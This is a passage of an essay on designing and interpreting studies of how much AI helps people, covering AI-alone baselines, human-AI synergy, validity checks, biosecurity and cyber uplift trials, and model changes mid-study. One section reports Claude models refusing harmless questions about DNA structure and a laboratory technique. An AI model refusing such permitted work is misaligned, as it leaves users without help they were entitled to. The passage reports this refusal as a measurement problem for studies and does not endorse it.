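| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

On the first two sets, people would have scored higher by pasting each question into a good model and copying the answer. The human pathogen result is about what they would have scored by copying from a randomly chosen model, although many other mixtures of good and bad judgment would produce the same average.

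Novices with AI clearly beat the best model only on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended tasks, but they list this exam's format as choosing a single answer. Participants may have done better because they could search the web and had a research tool that did so for them, while the models answered a single prompt. A few participants also found the questions from this exam and one other benchmark posted in full online, which could have raised their scores.

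The long virology exercise was the only benchmark that showed no gain. Both groups had received the key published paper for it, and the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The models were not given the paper when tested alone, so their scores on this exercise don't show what participants would have scored by copying the models' answers.

The meaning of the scores depends partly on how participants used the models. Zhang and colleagues report that 81% of novices with AI got direct answers to key questions from it and 83% tried to verify what it told them. (These can't both be percentages of 57 people, but they fit a base of 77, so some people were probably counted once per benchmark.) Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better. A careful participant who distrusts an unsupported answer may therefore score lower than one who accepts it, which is the opposite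 of what a test of scientific judgment should show. The association doesn't prove that deferring raised scores, but we would expect it when the models are more accurate than the people.

### Reading the person, the AI and the combination together

A study that compares only people with AI and people without it can't show whether the people in the AI group contributed anything. For that it needs an AI-alone baseline, the score the model gets on the same items with nobody involved. The combined score then falls into one of four places:

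| Combined score | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Above both the person and the AI | Each supplies something that the other lacks |
| Above the person, below the AI | The AI helps people, but they make its answers worse on average |
| Above the AI, below the person | The AI's mistakes mislead people who would do better without it |
| Below both | People tend to accept its bad advice and reject its good advice |

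*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls the result in the first row synergy, and any improvement over the person alone augmentation, which covers the first two rows. In an experiment it describes, people used the same kind of AI system for different jobs. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. On identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%.

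Where the AI makes one recommendation per case, a little algebra shows how well people must have judged its advice. If A is the AI's accuracy, s the share of its right answers that people reject, and c the share of its wrong answers that they correct,

combined accuracy = A(1 − s) + (1 − A)c

On the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes (0.17 / 0.27), even if they never rejected a right answer. On the hotel reviews, they must have rejected at least 5% of its right answers, and more if they corrected any wrong ones. The averages can't separate s from c any further. If the combined score equals the AI's, people might have accepted every answer, or they might have rejected ten right answers and corrected ten wrong ones. A study should therefore record what the AI recommended on each item and what the person did with it.

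The importance of the second row depends on the reader. An employer might ask why the person is needed, and the answer could be legal responsibility rather than accuracy. Someone assessing the risk of misuse should be more worried by a high AI-alone score, because people can learn to defer to the model. In that case, the combined score probably understates what practiced users could achieve.

### An AI-alone score depends on the prompt

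The baseline varies, though. Chang and colleagues compared people alone, people with a chatbot and the chatbot alone on 396 multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning. They paid 650 online workers a small bonus for each right answer and gave them either OpenAI's GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Half the workers had to try each question before asking the chatbot.

Benchmarks often make a model reply with a single letter, sometimes after showing it five solved examples. Scores from this format with examples differed from those of people using the chatbot by 21 percentage points on average. Giving the model the whole question and letting it answer freely, as a user would, reduced the average difference to 10 points. Researchers who used the single-letter score as a baseline could easily mistake the effect of a poor prompt for human skill.

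Even the better baseline predicted accuracy on individual questions poorly. Its correlation with the accuracy of people using the chatbot was about 0.45, but Chang and colleagues would have expected 0.88 or more if the two measured the same thing. The difference between the chatbots also shrank when people used them. GPT-4o alone scored 25 points higher than Llama alone, but people using GPT-4o scored only 9 points higher than people using Llama when they could go straight to the chatbot, and 5 points higher when they had to try the question first. Users sometimes left out part of the question, which lowered their scores with either model, and they sometimes caught the model's mistakes, which were more frequent with Llama.

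Both models are old now, and the exact gaps will have changed. It should still be good practice to give the model the same materials as the participants, let it answer as it normally would, run it repeatedly, and then test people too, whatever the model's results.

### What hundreds of experiments found

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments that scored people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. They measured differences in Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (by 0.64), which is augmentation, but worse than the better of the person and the AI alone (by 0.23), so there was no synergy.

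The average combines two kinds of experiment with different results. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The combination also did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something than on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, but only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

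Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and screen papers and extract the data. Their analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. The pattern was similar. People with AI scored 0.53 above people alone, but 0.35 below the better of people alone or AI alone (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52).

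Only 171 of the 1,955 results had an AI-alone baseline. The loss of 0.35 therefore comes from a small and possibly unusual part of the literature, and the other results can't show whether the people added anything. The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the pipeline. It also excluded technical reports and preprints, which left out the trials that AI companies describe in system cards.

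Using the better of two measured scores as the baseline also biases the comparison slightly against the combination, because the better score is more likely to have benefited from luck. Suppose a person and an AI each have a true score of 60%, measured with a standard error of 3 points. The higher of their two measured scores will average about 61.7%, so a combination with the same true score will appear to lose about 1.7 points on average. This bias is too small to explain much of the loss in a large experiment, but it can matter in one with few items or few people.

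Experimental design may explain some of the missing synergy. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed an earlier meta-analysis and found tentative signs of more synergy when participants learned whether their answers had been right. AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when participants got this feedback and with negative synergy when they didn't. A participant who never sees a result cannot discover that the chatbot is reliable on bank statements and poor on grants. Most tests withhold the answers for good reasons, but this means they measure how people use an AI before learning its weaknesses.

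### Separate abilities alone and with AI

If working with AI is a skill of its own, a test can estimate it separately. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, do this with a Bayesian item response model that gives each person one ability for working alone, θ, and another for working with AI, κ. The simplest model with that structure extends the Rasch model:

log-odds of success alone = θ − b

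log-odds of success with AI = κ + m − b

Here b is the item's difficulty and m is the contribution of the particular AI model. One can separate κ from m by setting the average κ to zero. A person's gain from AI is κ + m − θ for every item.

Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0.5 and the chatbot contributes 1. Ana's ability is θ = 1 working alone and κ = 0 working with AI, and Ben's is θ = −0.5 alone and κ = 0.5 with AI. Ana has a 62% chance of success with or without the chatbot. Ben's chance rises from 27% to 73% when he uses it. A foundation that used an unaided test to choose volunteers for work with a chatbot would pick Ana, even though Ben is more likely to succeed with it.

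Riedl and Weidmann applied their model to data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with GPT-4o, with Llama-3.1-8B, or alone. The AI models and subjects match those in ChatBench, so the data probably overlap heavily. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. People with high ability did best overall, but those with low ability gained the most from AI.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that treating θ and κ as distinct improved a measure of how well the statistical model predicts unseen answers by 50.9, about five times its standard error. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone. The gain was 0.80, which on the usual log-odds scale slightly more than doubles the odds of success. People who gained more on these questions also tended to gain more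 on questions the AI could solve (correlation 0.80). If people had only been copying the AI, we would expect gains only on the questions it could solve.

This is good evidence against pure copying, but an AI that gets a question wrong may still supply something useful. For example, it may give the right formula but make an arithmetic mistake. A participant who copies the formula and calculates correctly gets the point, though most of the credit belongs to the AI. Participants may also correct a wrong multiple-choice answer on a second attempt without any help from AI.

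Riedl and Weidmann found that κ was higher in people with better "theory of mind", the ability to work out what someone else knows and thinks. Theory of mind did not predict how well people did when they worked alone. Riedl and Rosas go further and write that access to AI brings no benefit when theory of mind is zero. They estimate the benefit at that point as −0.07, but the interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70. The upper end is nearly as large as the gain on the questions that the AI couldn't solve, so the data don't rule out a benefit.

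The significant "synergy" that Riedl and Weidmann report is an improvement over people alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues would call augmentation. In ChatBench, people with GPT-4o still did worse on math than GPT-4o by itself. Riedl and Rosas offer another definition, which splits the information that a person and an AI carry about an outcome into four parts:

total information = unique to the person + unique to the AI + shared by both + available only from the two together

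One definition limits "synergy" to the gain from combining what the person and the AI each know. For example, a volunteer might know that the charity closed its second office in February, while the chatbot notices a March rent payment for that office. The error shows up only when the two facts are combined. A team can have a lot of synergy in this sense and still score below the AI alone if the person overrules the AI too often. A paper that reports synergy should therefore state which baseline or definition it used.

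### Tasks that the chatbot couldn't solve

Another approach is to choose tasks that participants can't solve by copying the chatbot's answer. In early 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues did this with consultants at Boston Consulting Group for *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*. They randomly assigned 986 consultants to training in either ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4 at the time, or ordinary resources such as the programming site Stack Overflow. Of these, 573 began the study and 487 finished.

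Each consultant received two of three 90-minute data science tasks: cleaning data in Python, answering questions about statistics, and building a model to predict football results. The company's data scientists designed the tasks with OpenAI staff so that ChatGPT would be a useful guide but would get the answer wrong on its own. Another 44 data scientists did the tasks without AI to provide a reference score. Measured against that reference, the consultants with ChatGPT outscored the control group by 49 percentage points on data cleaning, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction.

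The design rules out copying as the explanation for a fully correct answer, but few people produced one. According to an earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, five people with ChatGPT and nobody in the control group got a perfect score on the coding task. The team therefore used the percentage of correct steps as the main outcome. A chatbot that can't complete the task can still get eight of ten steps right, and anyone who pasted in its code would score 80%. The AI-alone baseline has to be scored by the same rule as the participants' work, or it can't show how much of their score came from copying.

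Because the tasks were selected this way, the gains apply only to work that GPT-4 could assist with but not finish. They might be much larger on work it could do outright. Deleting questions that people can answer with a search engine has the opposite effect, by making the control group look worse.

After the tasks, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT. The group that had used it did no better than the control group. The earlier version concluded that people retained little or no knowledge, while the newer one states only that there is no evidence they learned more. The newer wording is better supported, because the test could have missed a small difference. If the five questions together had a reliability of 0.56, as five typical items would, a study with 487 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, and a lower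 chance of detecting a smaller one. One question asked for the probability of three heads in three coin tosses, which people wouldn't necessarily learn from three hours of data science.

After using ChatGPT, the consultants judged its abilities less accurately than the control group did. On four problems that GPT-4 couldn't solve, they put its chance of success 5 to 10 percentage points higher. A score earned with ChatGPT would not have shown this difference in judgment.

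### Performance now and ability later

Performance with AI and learning are different outcomes, and they can move in opposite directions. In Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers, the AI group finished its tasks about as fast as the control group but scored 17 points lower on the quiz that followed. A study can measure both outcomes by randomizing twice, first to practice with or without AI and then to a test with or without it. The foundation's pass rates on a second folder of accounts might be:

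| | Tested without chatbot | Tested with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Practiced without chatbot | 40% | 60% |
| Practiced with chatbot | 32% | 68% |

In the top row, access to the chatbot raises the pass rate by 20 points for people who have never practiced with it. In the left column, practicing with the chatbot lowers the pass rate by 8 points when it is taken away. In the right column, where the chatbot is available, the same practice raises the pass rate by 8 points because people have learned to use it. A charity whose volunteers will always have a chatbot should look at the right column, while one that needs someone to notice when the chatbot is wrong has more reason to worry about the left.

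The design needs many participants. With 200 volunteers, each cell would have 50 people, and the standard error of the 8-point loss would be nearly 10 points. The foundation would need about 560 people per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of that size.

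## Whether test scores predict performance outside the test

Suppose the foundation sends its volunteers to real charities, and a year later an accountant rechecks every set of books they checked and counts the errors each volunteer missed. If the volunteers who found more of the twelve planted errors in the test also missed fewer real ones, the foundation has good evidence that its test measures something useful. The accountant's count is a criterion, an outcome outside the test that the score is supposed to predict.

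Few teams ever get such a count, so they also rely on two cheaper checks:

| Check | Data it needs | Result that would count against the test |
|---|---|---|
| Known groups: do experts outscore novices? | Scores from two groups that clearly differ in the ability | The groups score about the same |
| Convergent: do related measures agree? | Two different measures of the same ability, taken on the same people | A weak correlation, or one no stronger than with an unrelated test |
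| Criterion: does the score predict real performance? | Scores now and outcomes later, for low scorers as well as high scorers | Low scorers do just as well later |

The question sets that Zhang and colleagues gave to novices pass the known-groups check. Without AI, experts got 22.2% of the virology questions right and novices got 5.1%. On the sister test about human pathogens, experts got 31.0% and novices 10.4%. This is reassuring, but the check isn't very demanding, since a plain vocabulary test would probably have separated the two groups as well. Experts also read technical English quickly, and the virologists had answered questions in their own specialties. Most of the novices were hourly staff with no bonus for right answers, so they may have tried less hard.

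A study can check whether its tasks reward expertise by including both experts and students. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. OpenAI randomly split each group between internet access alone and internet access plus GPT-4. The check is to compare the biologists and students who had only the internet. If there were 25 of each, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

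In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline or shop customers on τ-bench, a benchmark for AI customer-service agents. The benchmark scores each conversation automatically by checking whether the final database matches the expected one. These scores were largely unrelated to how people rated the quality of the service, so neither measure is a good substitute for the other.

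Agreement between benchmarks can also mislead, because many benchmark scores seem highly correlated across different domains, as METR (2026) remarks. If models' virology scores rise and fall with their math scores, agreement between two virology benchmarks is weak evidence that either measures virology in particular. A convincing check therefore also includes a measure of something else, as Markus and colleagues' comparison with self-ratings did. Correlations across models also may not hold across people, so a benchmark can rank twenty models correctly and still be useless for predicting which volunteers will do well with any one of them.

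### How a narrow range hides a correlation

Even a good test can look useless if a team follows up only people who scored much the same. Let r be the correlation in the full group, and let u be the standard deviation of test scores among those followed up, divided by the standard deviation in the full group. When the test score decides who gets followed up,

correlation after selection = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

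Suppose the correlation between test scores and later performance is 0.5 among all volunteers, but the foundation sends only the top-scoring half to real charities. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of scores in that half is 0.60 times that of all volunteers (u = 0.60), and the correlation drops to 0.33. The foundation would then need about 70 people instead of 29 to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. It can fix this by also sending some low scorers and having someone check their work.

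Noise weakens the correlation further, multiplying it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the test has a reliability of 0.7 and the accountant's count has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.30 even without selection.

The Active Site trial deliberately enrolled people with a narrow range of biology experience. Hong and colleagues report that 84% of participants scored between 0 and 10 on a 30-point survey of that experience. Within such a group, experience could hardly predict success even if it matters a great deal. The nonverbal reasoning test did predict success at growing cells. Its odds ratio of 1.95 in the control group corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 with an underlying tendency to succeed, with an interval from about 0.06 to 0.56. So a test with no biology content, taken outside the laboratory, had some predictive value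 for work inside it.

### Criteria that researchers can observe

Misuse researchers cannot observe the outcome that their tests are meant to predict, which is an attack, but they can test some of the steps between a score on written work and that outcome. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a rubric that scores laboratory protocols from 1 to 10, where a score under 5 means an essential component is missing. The institute then tried selected AI-written protocols in a laboratory to see whether they worked.

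Few written tests have criterion evidence of this kind, but a narrow range of scores can undermine it here as well. If a laboratory tried only protocols that had scored 8 or more, and all of them worked, the results would not test the cutoff at 5. The laboratory would also have to try some that scored 3 and 4 to find out whether protocols below the cutoff actually fail. A protocol that works for a trained technician may still fail for a novice.

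In a small trial before releasing its model Beam, Reflection AI had novices write plans with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, another developer's model. The company scored the plans for 14 elements that a protocol should contain to succeed in a laboratory, and plans written with Beam scored lower. The company states that nobody tried the plans out and that the exercise doesn't measure hands-on skill, troubleshooting or access to materials. These gaps matter less for comparing two models than for judging absolute risk, because a rubric that is equally generous to both models still ranks them correctly. The rubric would rank them wrongly if one model tended to write plans that look complete but don't work.

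In cybersecurity, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a randomized trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Participants worked on set challenges, so their results are test scores too. These scores could be compared with how the same people perform months later in an authorized attack on a company's real network, an exercise companies already pay for. Follow-up would be even easier in law firms, which keep records of work that a supervisor had to redo, and in schools, which keep records of later grades.

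METR proposes running laboratory trials regularly, perhaps twice a year, to validate the benchmarks that companies run on every model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, so METR considers a lack of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Evidence would still accumulate slowly. With one model per trial, five years of trials would give ten data points, and a correlation of 0.6 between benchmark scores and trial results would have a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. Testing several models in each trial would help, and METR expects adding a model to be straightforward once a team has recruited participants.

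A laboratory trial also only approximates real-world conditions. METR acknowledges that nobody knows yet whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. For example, participants may be slow to learn to use the AI, while a determined attacker could have months to practice.

### Large gains on paper, small gains in the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues found large gains on written questions and computer tasks, and UK AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. The Active Site trial found no clear gain in an actual laboratory. Odds ratios put the three studies on one scale:

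| Outcome | Setting | Odds ratio | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and coding or design tasks | On a computer | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Writing a feasible protocol | On a computer | 4.7 | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Growing cells | Laboratory | 1.8 | 0.9 to 3.5 |
| Molecular cloning | Laboratory | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.9 |
| Virus production | Laboratory | 1.7 | 0.7 to 4.1 |
| All three laboratory tasks | Laboratory | 0.8 | 0.2 to 3.0 |

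The gap between Zhang and colleagues' results and those of the laboratory study probably isn't due to differences in the AI models. Participants in both studies could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, among others, though only 11% of Zhang and colleagues' participants used Opus 4.

Low statistical power explains part of the difference. The interval for virus production reaches 4.1, so that result is compatible with a benefit about as large as the one on the written test. The cloning result is not compatible with the written-test benefit of 4.16, because its interval stops at 1.9 and the result is more than three standard errors away. With more participants, the trial might well have found a benefit on some tasks, but probably not the same benefit on every task.

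The pattern across tasks doesn't fit well with the popular explanation that laboratory work needs skills that text can't teach. The explanation has some support, since participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. But biologists usually learn to grow cells by working beside a mentor, yet AI seemed to help most with this task, and participants with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average. AI helped least with cloning, where the recoding by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that many people went wrong in choices they made on a screen.

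SecureBio filtered searchable questions out of the virology test, but nobody removed laboratory tasks that the internet could help with. In the earlier example of 100 draft questions, this kind of filter raises the odds ratio from 2.0 to 9.5. Not all of the eight benchmarks were filtered this way, so the filter can't explain the whole gap, but it could explain much of the gain on the virology questions.

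The participants also differed, but mostly in ways that don't explain the results. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lack the background to recognize a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. But the people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions came from fields such as English and philosophy, and they gained more than the Active Site participants, half of whom were in the biological sciences. Experience with AI may explain some of the difference, since some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had evaluated language models before.

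Some participants used the AI poorly in the laboratory, where 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Novices also used it poorly on written tests, where models working alone often beat the novices using them, but the gains were still large. Poor use can therefore explain the gap only if it was worse in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users had 1.39 times the odds of growing cells successfully, but the interval of 0.71 to 2.73 is consistent with anything from some harm to a large benefit. UK AISI reports from its internal studies that novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed at laboratory tasks. Neither result shows the effect of heavier use, because diligent people ask more questions and so do people who are stuck.

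The selection of items and the models' specific mistakes in cloning seem to be better explanations than poor manual skill, though low statistical power makes the results harder to interpret. How much each factor contributes is unknown.

### Testing the same people both ways

The two studies differ in participants, items, scoring, time limits and incentives, so it is impossible to tell how much each difference contributed to the gap between their results. A third study with different people and items would introduce several more differences.

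A study that could settle the matter would give both instruments to the same people, using a harmless procedure such as the routine work with bacteria in the Los Alamos pilot:

1. Recruit mostly novices, but include some people with a year or two of laboratory courses, so that the range of ability isn't too narrow.
2. Give everyone a written test without AI. Its questions cover the same steps as the laboratory tasks, and nobody removes the ones that people can look up.
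3. Randomly assign people to AI or to internet search alone. They keep the same access for a second written test and for the laboratory work, and half of them do the laboratory work first, in case the written test teaches them something.
4. Within each group, give a random half a correct protocol written by an expert before they start the laboratory work.

Steps 2 and 3 show whether AI helps the same people less in the laboratory than on a written test of the same content. Step 4 shows whether people fail for lack of information or lack of hands-on skill. If people with the expert's protocol succeed much more often than the others, the others lacked information. If they fail just as often, the obstacle is probably hands-on skill. The study would also produce a correlation between written and laboratory results for each group. It might be 0.5 without AI and 0.2 with it, because a chatbot can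 improve everyone's written answers without improving their hands-on skill.

The required sample sizes are manageable. Suppose 30% of the control group succeeds on each instrument, and AI multiplies the odds of success by 4 on paper and by 1.5 in the laboratory. If a person's two results are unrelated, the study would need about 150 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that these two effects differ. If the results correlate at 0.4, differences between people partly cancel out and about 90 per group are enough, which is slightly more than Active Site had. Step 4 would need more people.

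### Medical decisions by members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, kept the medical problems the same and changed who described them to the model. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of patients drawn from ten medical scenarios, and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they liked. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, and other doctors supplied the lists of relevant conditions.

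When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right action in less than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's. People using the models therefore missed the condition in at least 64% of the cases where the model alone would have identified one (1 − 0.345 / 0.949), even if they never found a condition that the model would have missed.

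Chang and colleagues looked at exam questions that GPT-4o always got right by itself but that people using it got wrong. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. In 69% of the conversations, the person's first real message was not a close copy of the question, and it often left out something essential. This is some evidence that the failures came less often from people ignoring correct answers than from the model not getting what it needed to give good advice.

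Neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with another language model playing the patient predicted the failures that Bean and colleagues found. Their study is a limited criterion, though, because the participants weren't ill. Someone with a real headache can answer follow-up questions that the scenario doesn't cover, and has a stronger reason to keep asking. The models are also old by now. The study is good evidence that a model's own score can fail to predict how well its users decide, but it doesn't show how patients fare with current systems.

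### Simulated participants

Recruiting people to validate a test is expensive, so researchers have tried using language models as simulated participants. These simulations are useful for validation only if they fail on the same items that people do.

Chang and colleagues tested this with a simulated user built on GPT-4o, which discussed each exam question with a chatbot and then chose an answer. They compared its accuracy on each question with that of real users:

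| Method of predicting real users' accuracy | Correlation, GPT-4o as chatbot | Correlation, Llama as chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user, no special training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot alone, given the whole question | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Without special training, the simulated user predicted people's results less accurately than testing the AI without a user. It rarely made the mistakes people make, so it got a perfect score on far too many questions. Training it on people's conversations about 237 questions improved its predictions for 159 new ones. A trained simulation can therefore extend data from people to more questions of the same kind, but the team has to collect that data first.

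Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with real people on the customer-service tasks. They combined six measures of resemblance, including communication style, reactions to the agent's errors and ratings of the service, into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

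The combined index can mislead someone who only wants to predict success rates. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and compared the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers in each band. With GPT-4o playing the customer, the average gap was 9.6 percentage points, slightly more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people. GPT-4o resembled people much less in communication style, where it scored 31.5 against 87.4 for people. A simulator can therefore produce roughly accurate average success rates without behaving much like a person, although averages within a band can hide large errors on single tasks.

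Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users of an AI agent with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a team that validated a test on simulated users alone could miss that it works badly for these groups.

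Results from other kinds of task are mixed. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found hints of bias and a lack of depth when GPT-4o simulated 30 people. They present this as a case study of the difficulties rather than a general judgment on simulation, which is sensible with so few participants. Kuo and colleagues got more encouraging results when they checked their workload predictions against ratings from 162 people.

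Simulation is least suited to the known-groups check, which tests whether groups known to differ in skill score differently. If a team asks a model to play a novice and then an expert, and the "expert" scores higher, the team has learned only how the model portrays novices and experts. Simulated participants are safer to use for finding faults such as an ambiguous instruction or a missing file before people take the test, because a researcher can confirm each fault by inspecting the test.

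## What happens when the model changes

A study of people working with AI tests one model at one time, but developers release new models every few months. This causes three problems. The model may change during the study, so participants don't all get the same help. Few people may still use the model by the time anyone reads the result. The test items may also become less useful, because their answers leak or newer models can solve them alone. Solving one of these problems can make another worse. For example, freezing the model for the length of a study keeps the help consistent, but the result goes out of date sooner.

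### Changes during the study

A practitioner working on a cybersecurity experiment told Paskov and colleagues that the public models could run code and install software tools when the team began designing the experiment. Later, what was nominally the same model refused many more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues rate only one of the nine challenges they identified, a model changing during a study, as native to AI, with little precedent in other trials.

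Refusals can vary even within one version. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Claude Opus refused harmless questions about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. The newer Opus 5.5 refused a question about a laboratory technique, although a specialist had scored Opus 5's answer to the same question at 75%. One researcher's questions are not enough to estimate how often this happens, but a newer version can clearly be less helpful to some users.

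A model change does the least harm to a study when it reaches everyone at once. Suppose 30% of the foundation's control group pass the accounts test. The old version of the chatbot raises this to 40%, and the new version, which replaces it halfway through two months of testing, raises it to 60%. If the foundation tests the same number of people from each group every week, 50% of the AI group pass, 20 points more than in the control group. The old version's effect is 10 points and the new version's is 30, but the comparison is still a fair measure of the effect of access to the changing system over those two months. The difference depends on the testing schedule. If 80 of the 100 people in the AI group had taken the test in the first month, it would be only 14 points.

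A change that affects participants unevenly is harder to deal with. If the developer gives the new version to half the accounts and doesn't announce which, the foundation can't tell which version each participant used. If heavy users get it first, nobody can separate the benefit of the new version from the benefit of experience. Safety filters can cause a less obvious imbalance because they react to what people type. If technical questions trigger them more often, the volunteers who know the most lose the chatbot's help most often, and the results may wrongly suggest that skilled people gain little from AI.

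The risk grows with the length of the study. Hong and colleagues deliberately added new models to their eight-week laboratory trial, giving each to the whole AI group when it came out. GPT-5 arrived on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so participants had GPT-5 for 12 sessions and Opus 4.1 for only five. This kept the comparison with the control group fair but made comparisons between tasks less clear. The RNA measurement task opened on day 23, so GPT-5 was available for 12 of its 17 sessions, a much larger share than for the tasks that opened early. If AI helped more on one task than on another, the difference could therefore be partly due to which models were available.

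The newer models didn't make participants more enthusiastic. Between week 2 and week 8, people in the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the control group became more convinced that it would have helped.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through data collection by Zhang and colleagues, who added it to the models participants could use. Only 11% of participants used it. The researchers found no significant effect on the results, but with so few users they could have detected only a very large one. Their method of assigning tasks gave better protection. Participants who alternated between working with and without AI always took their next task from the question set with the fewest completed tasks. This spread both conditions and all the sets fairly evenly over the two months, so a new model couldn't benefit one set much more than another. Any team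 that uses several sets of items can do the same with almost no extra effort.

### Snapshots and version logs

A model snapshot is an identified version of a model that does not change during a study. Paskov and colleagues recommend that developers guarantee access to a snapshot for as long as a study lasts, and label both the model and the system around it. The system needs its own label because a developer can change a chatbot's hidden instructions, safety filters and tools, such as web search, without changing the model.

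Teams should also log each conversation's date, model version, settings, available tools and refusals. Because the developer may not disclose every change to the model, a team can also send the chatbot the same 50 harmless questions every morning. If it usually refuses two of them and one day refuses seven, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, which would produce seven or more refusals on fewer than one morning in 250. Over 60 mornings, however, the probability of at least one such false alarm is about one in five, so the team should repeat the questions before interrupting the study.

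Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a team the most control because the team can keep a copy indefinitely. Two of them scored 85% on the question where bede.im reports a score of 75% for Opus 5. But a study of an open-weight model is of limited use to someone deciding about a different product.

Whether to freeze the model or let it change depends on the decision the study will inform. A developer that wants to know whether a particular release is safe needs a study that freezes that release. A charity deciding whether to pay for a year of chatbot access might learn more from a study in which the chatbot changes for everyone, as it will during the year.

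### How results go out of date

The Active Site trial needed the full attention of four people for over a year, though METR expects later trials can be faster. Hong and colleagues published the results six months after the last session. They warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could enable, because specialized biology models were already improving and novices will probably get better at using AI.

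A cybersecurity result became outdated even faster. RAND finished its trial with 157 participants in January 2026. Participants generally struggled even with AI and almost never solved the harder challenges, and the uplift was not statistically significant. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), published in June, nevertheless concludes that AI available in April made offensive capabilities much more widely accessible than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise.

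Their study compares AI agents with people, so it isn't a second measurement of uplift. But an AI's ability translates more directly into a novice's ability on a computer, where an agent can do much of the work itself, than in a laboratory, where somebody still has to carry out the advice by hand.

Rodriguez and colleagues, who recoded the cloning task from the Active Site trial, also looked at whether newer models would have given better advice. They used the transcripts to find where the chatbots had misled participants, and compared the mid-2025 models with models from 2026. The older models made several serious mistakes that the newer ones don't make, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method for joining them. The older models also performed much worse with poorly written prompts. This improvement may matter more to novices, who often don't know which details to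 include. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future studies could find greater uplift.

On the recoding, 31 people in the AI group ended up with the wrong pieces or method. If better advice had corrected all 31, and they had then done as well at the bench as those who chose correctly, about 13 more would have succeeded, and the group's success rate on cloning would have risen from 16% to about 32%. If none of the 31 had the skill to finish, the rate would have stayed at 16%. The transcripts can't show which estimate is closer.

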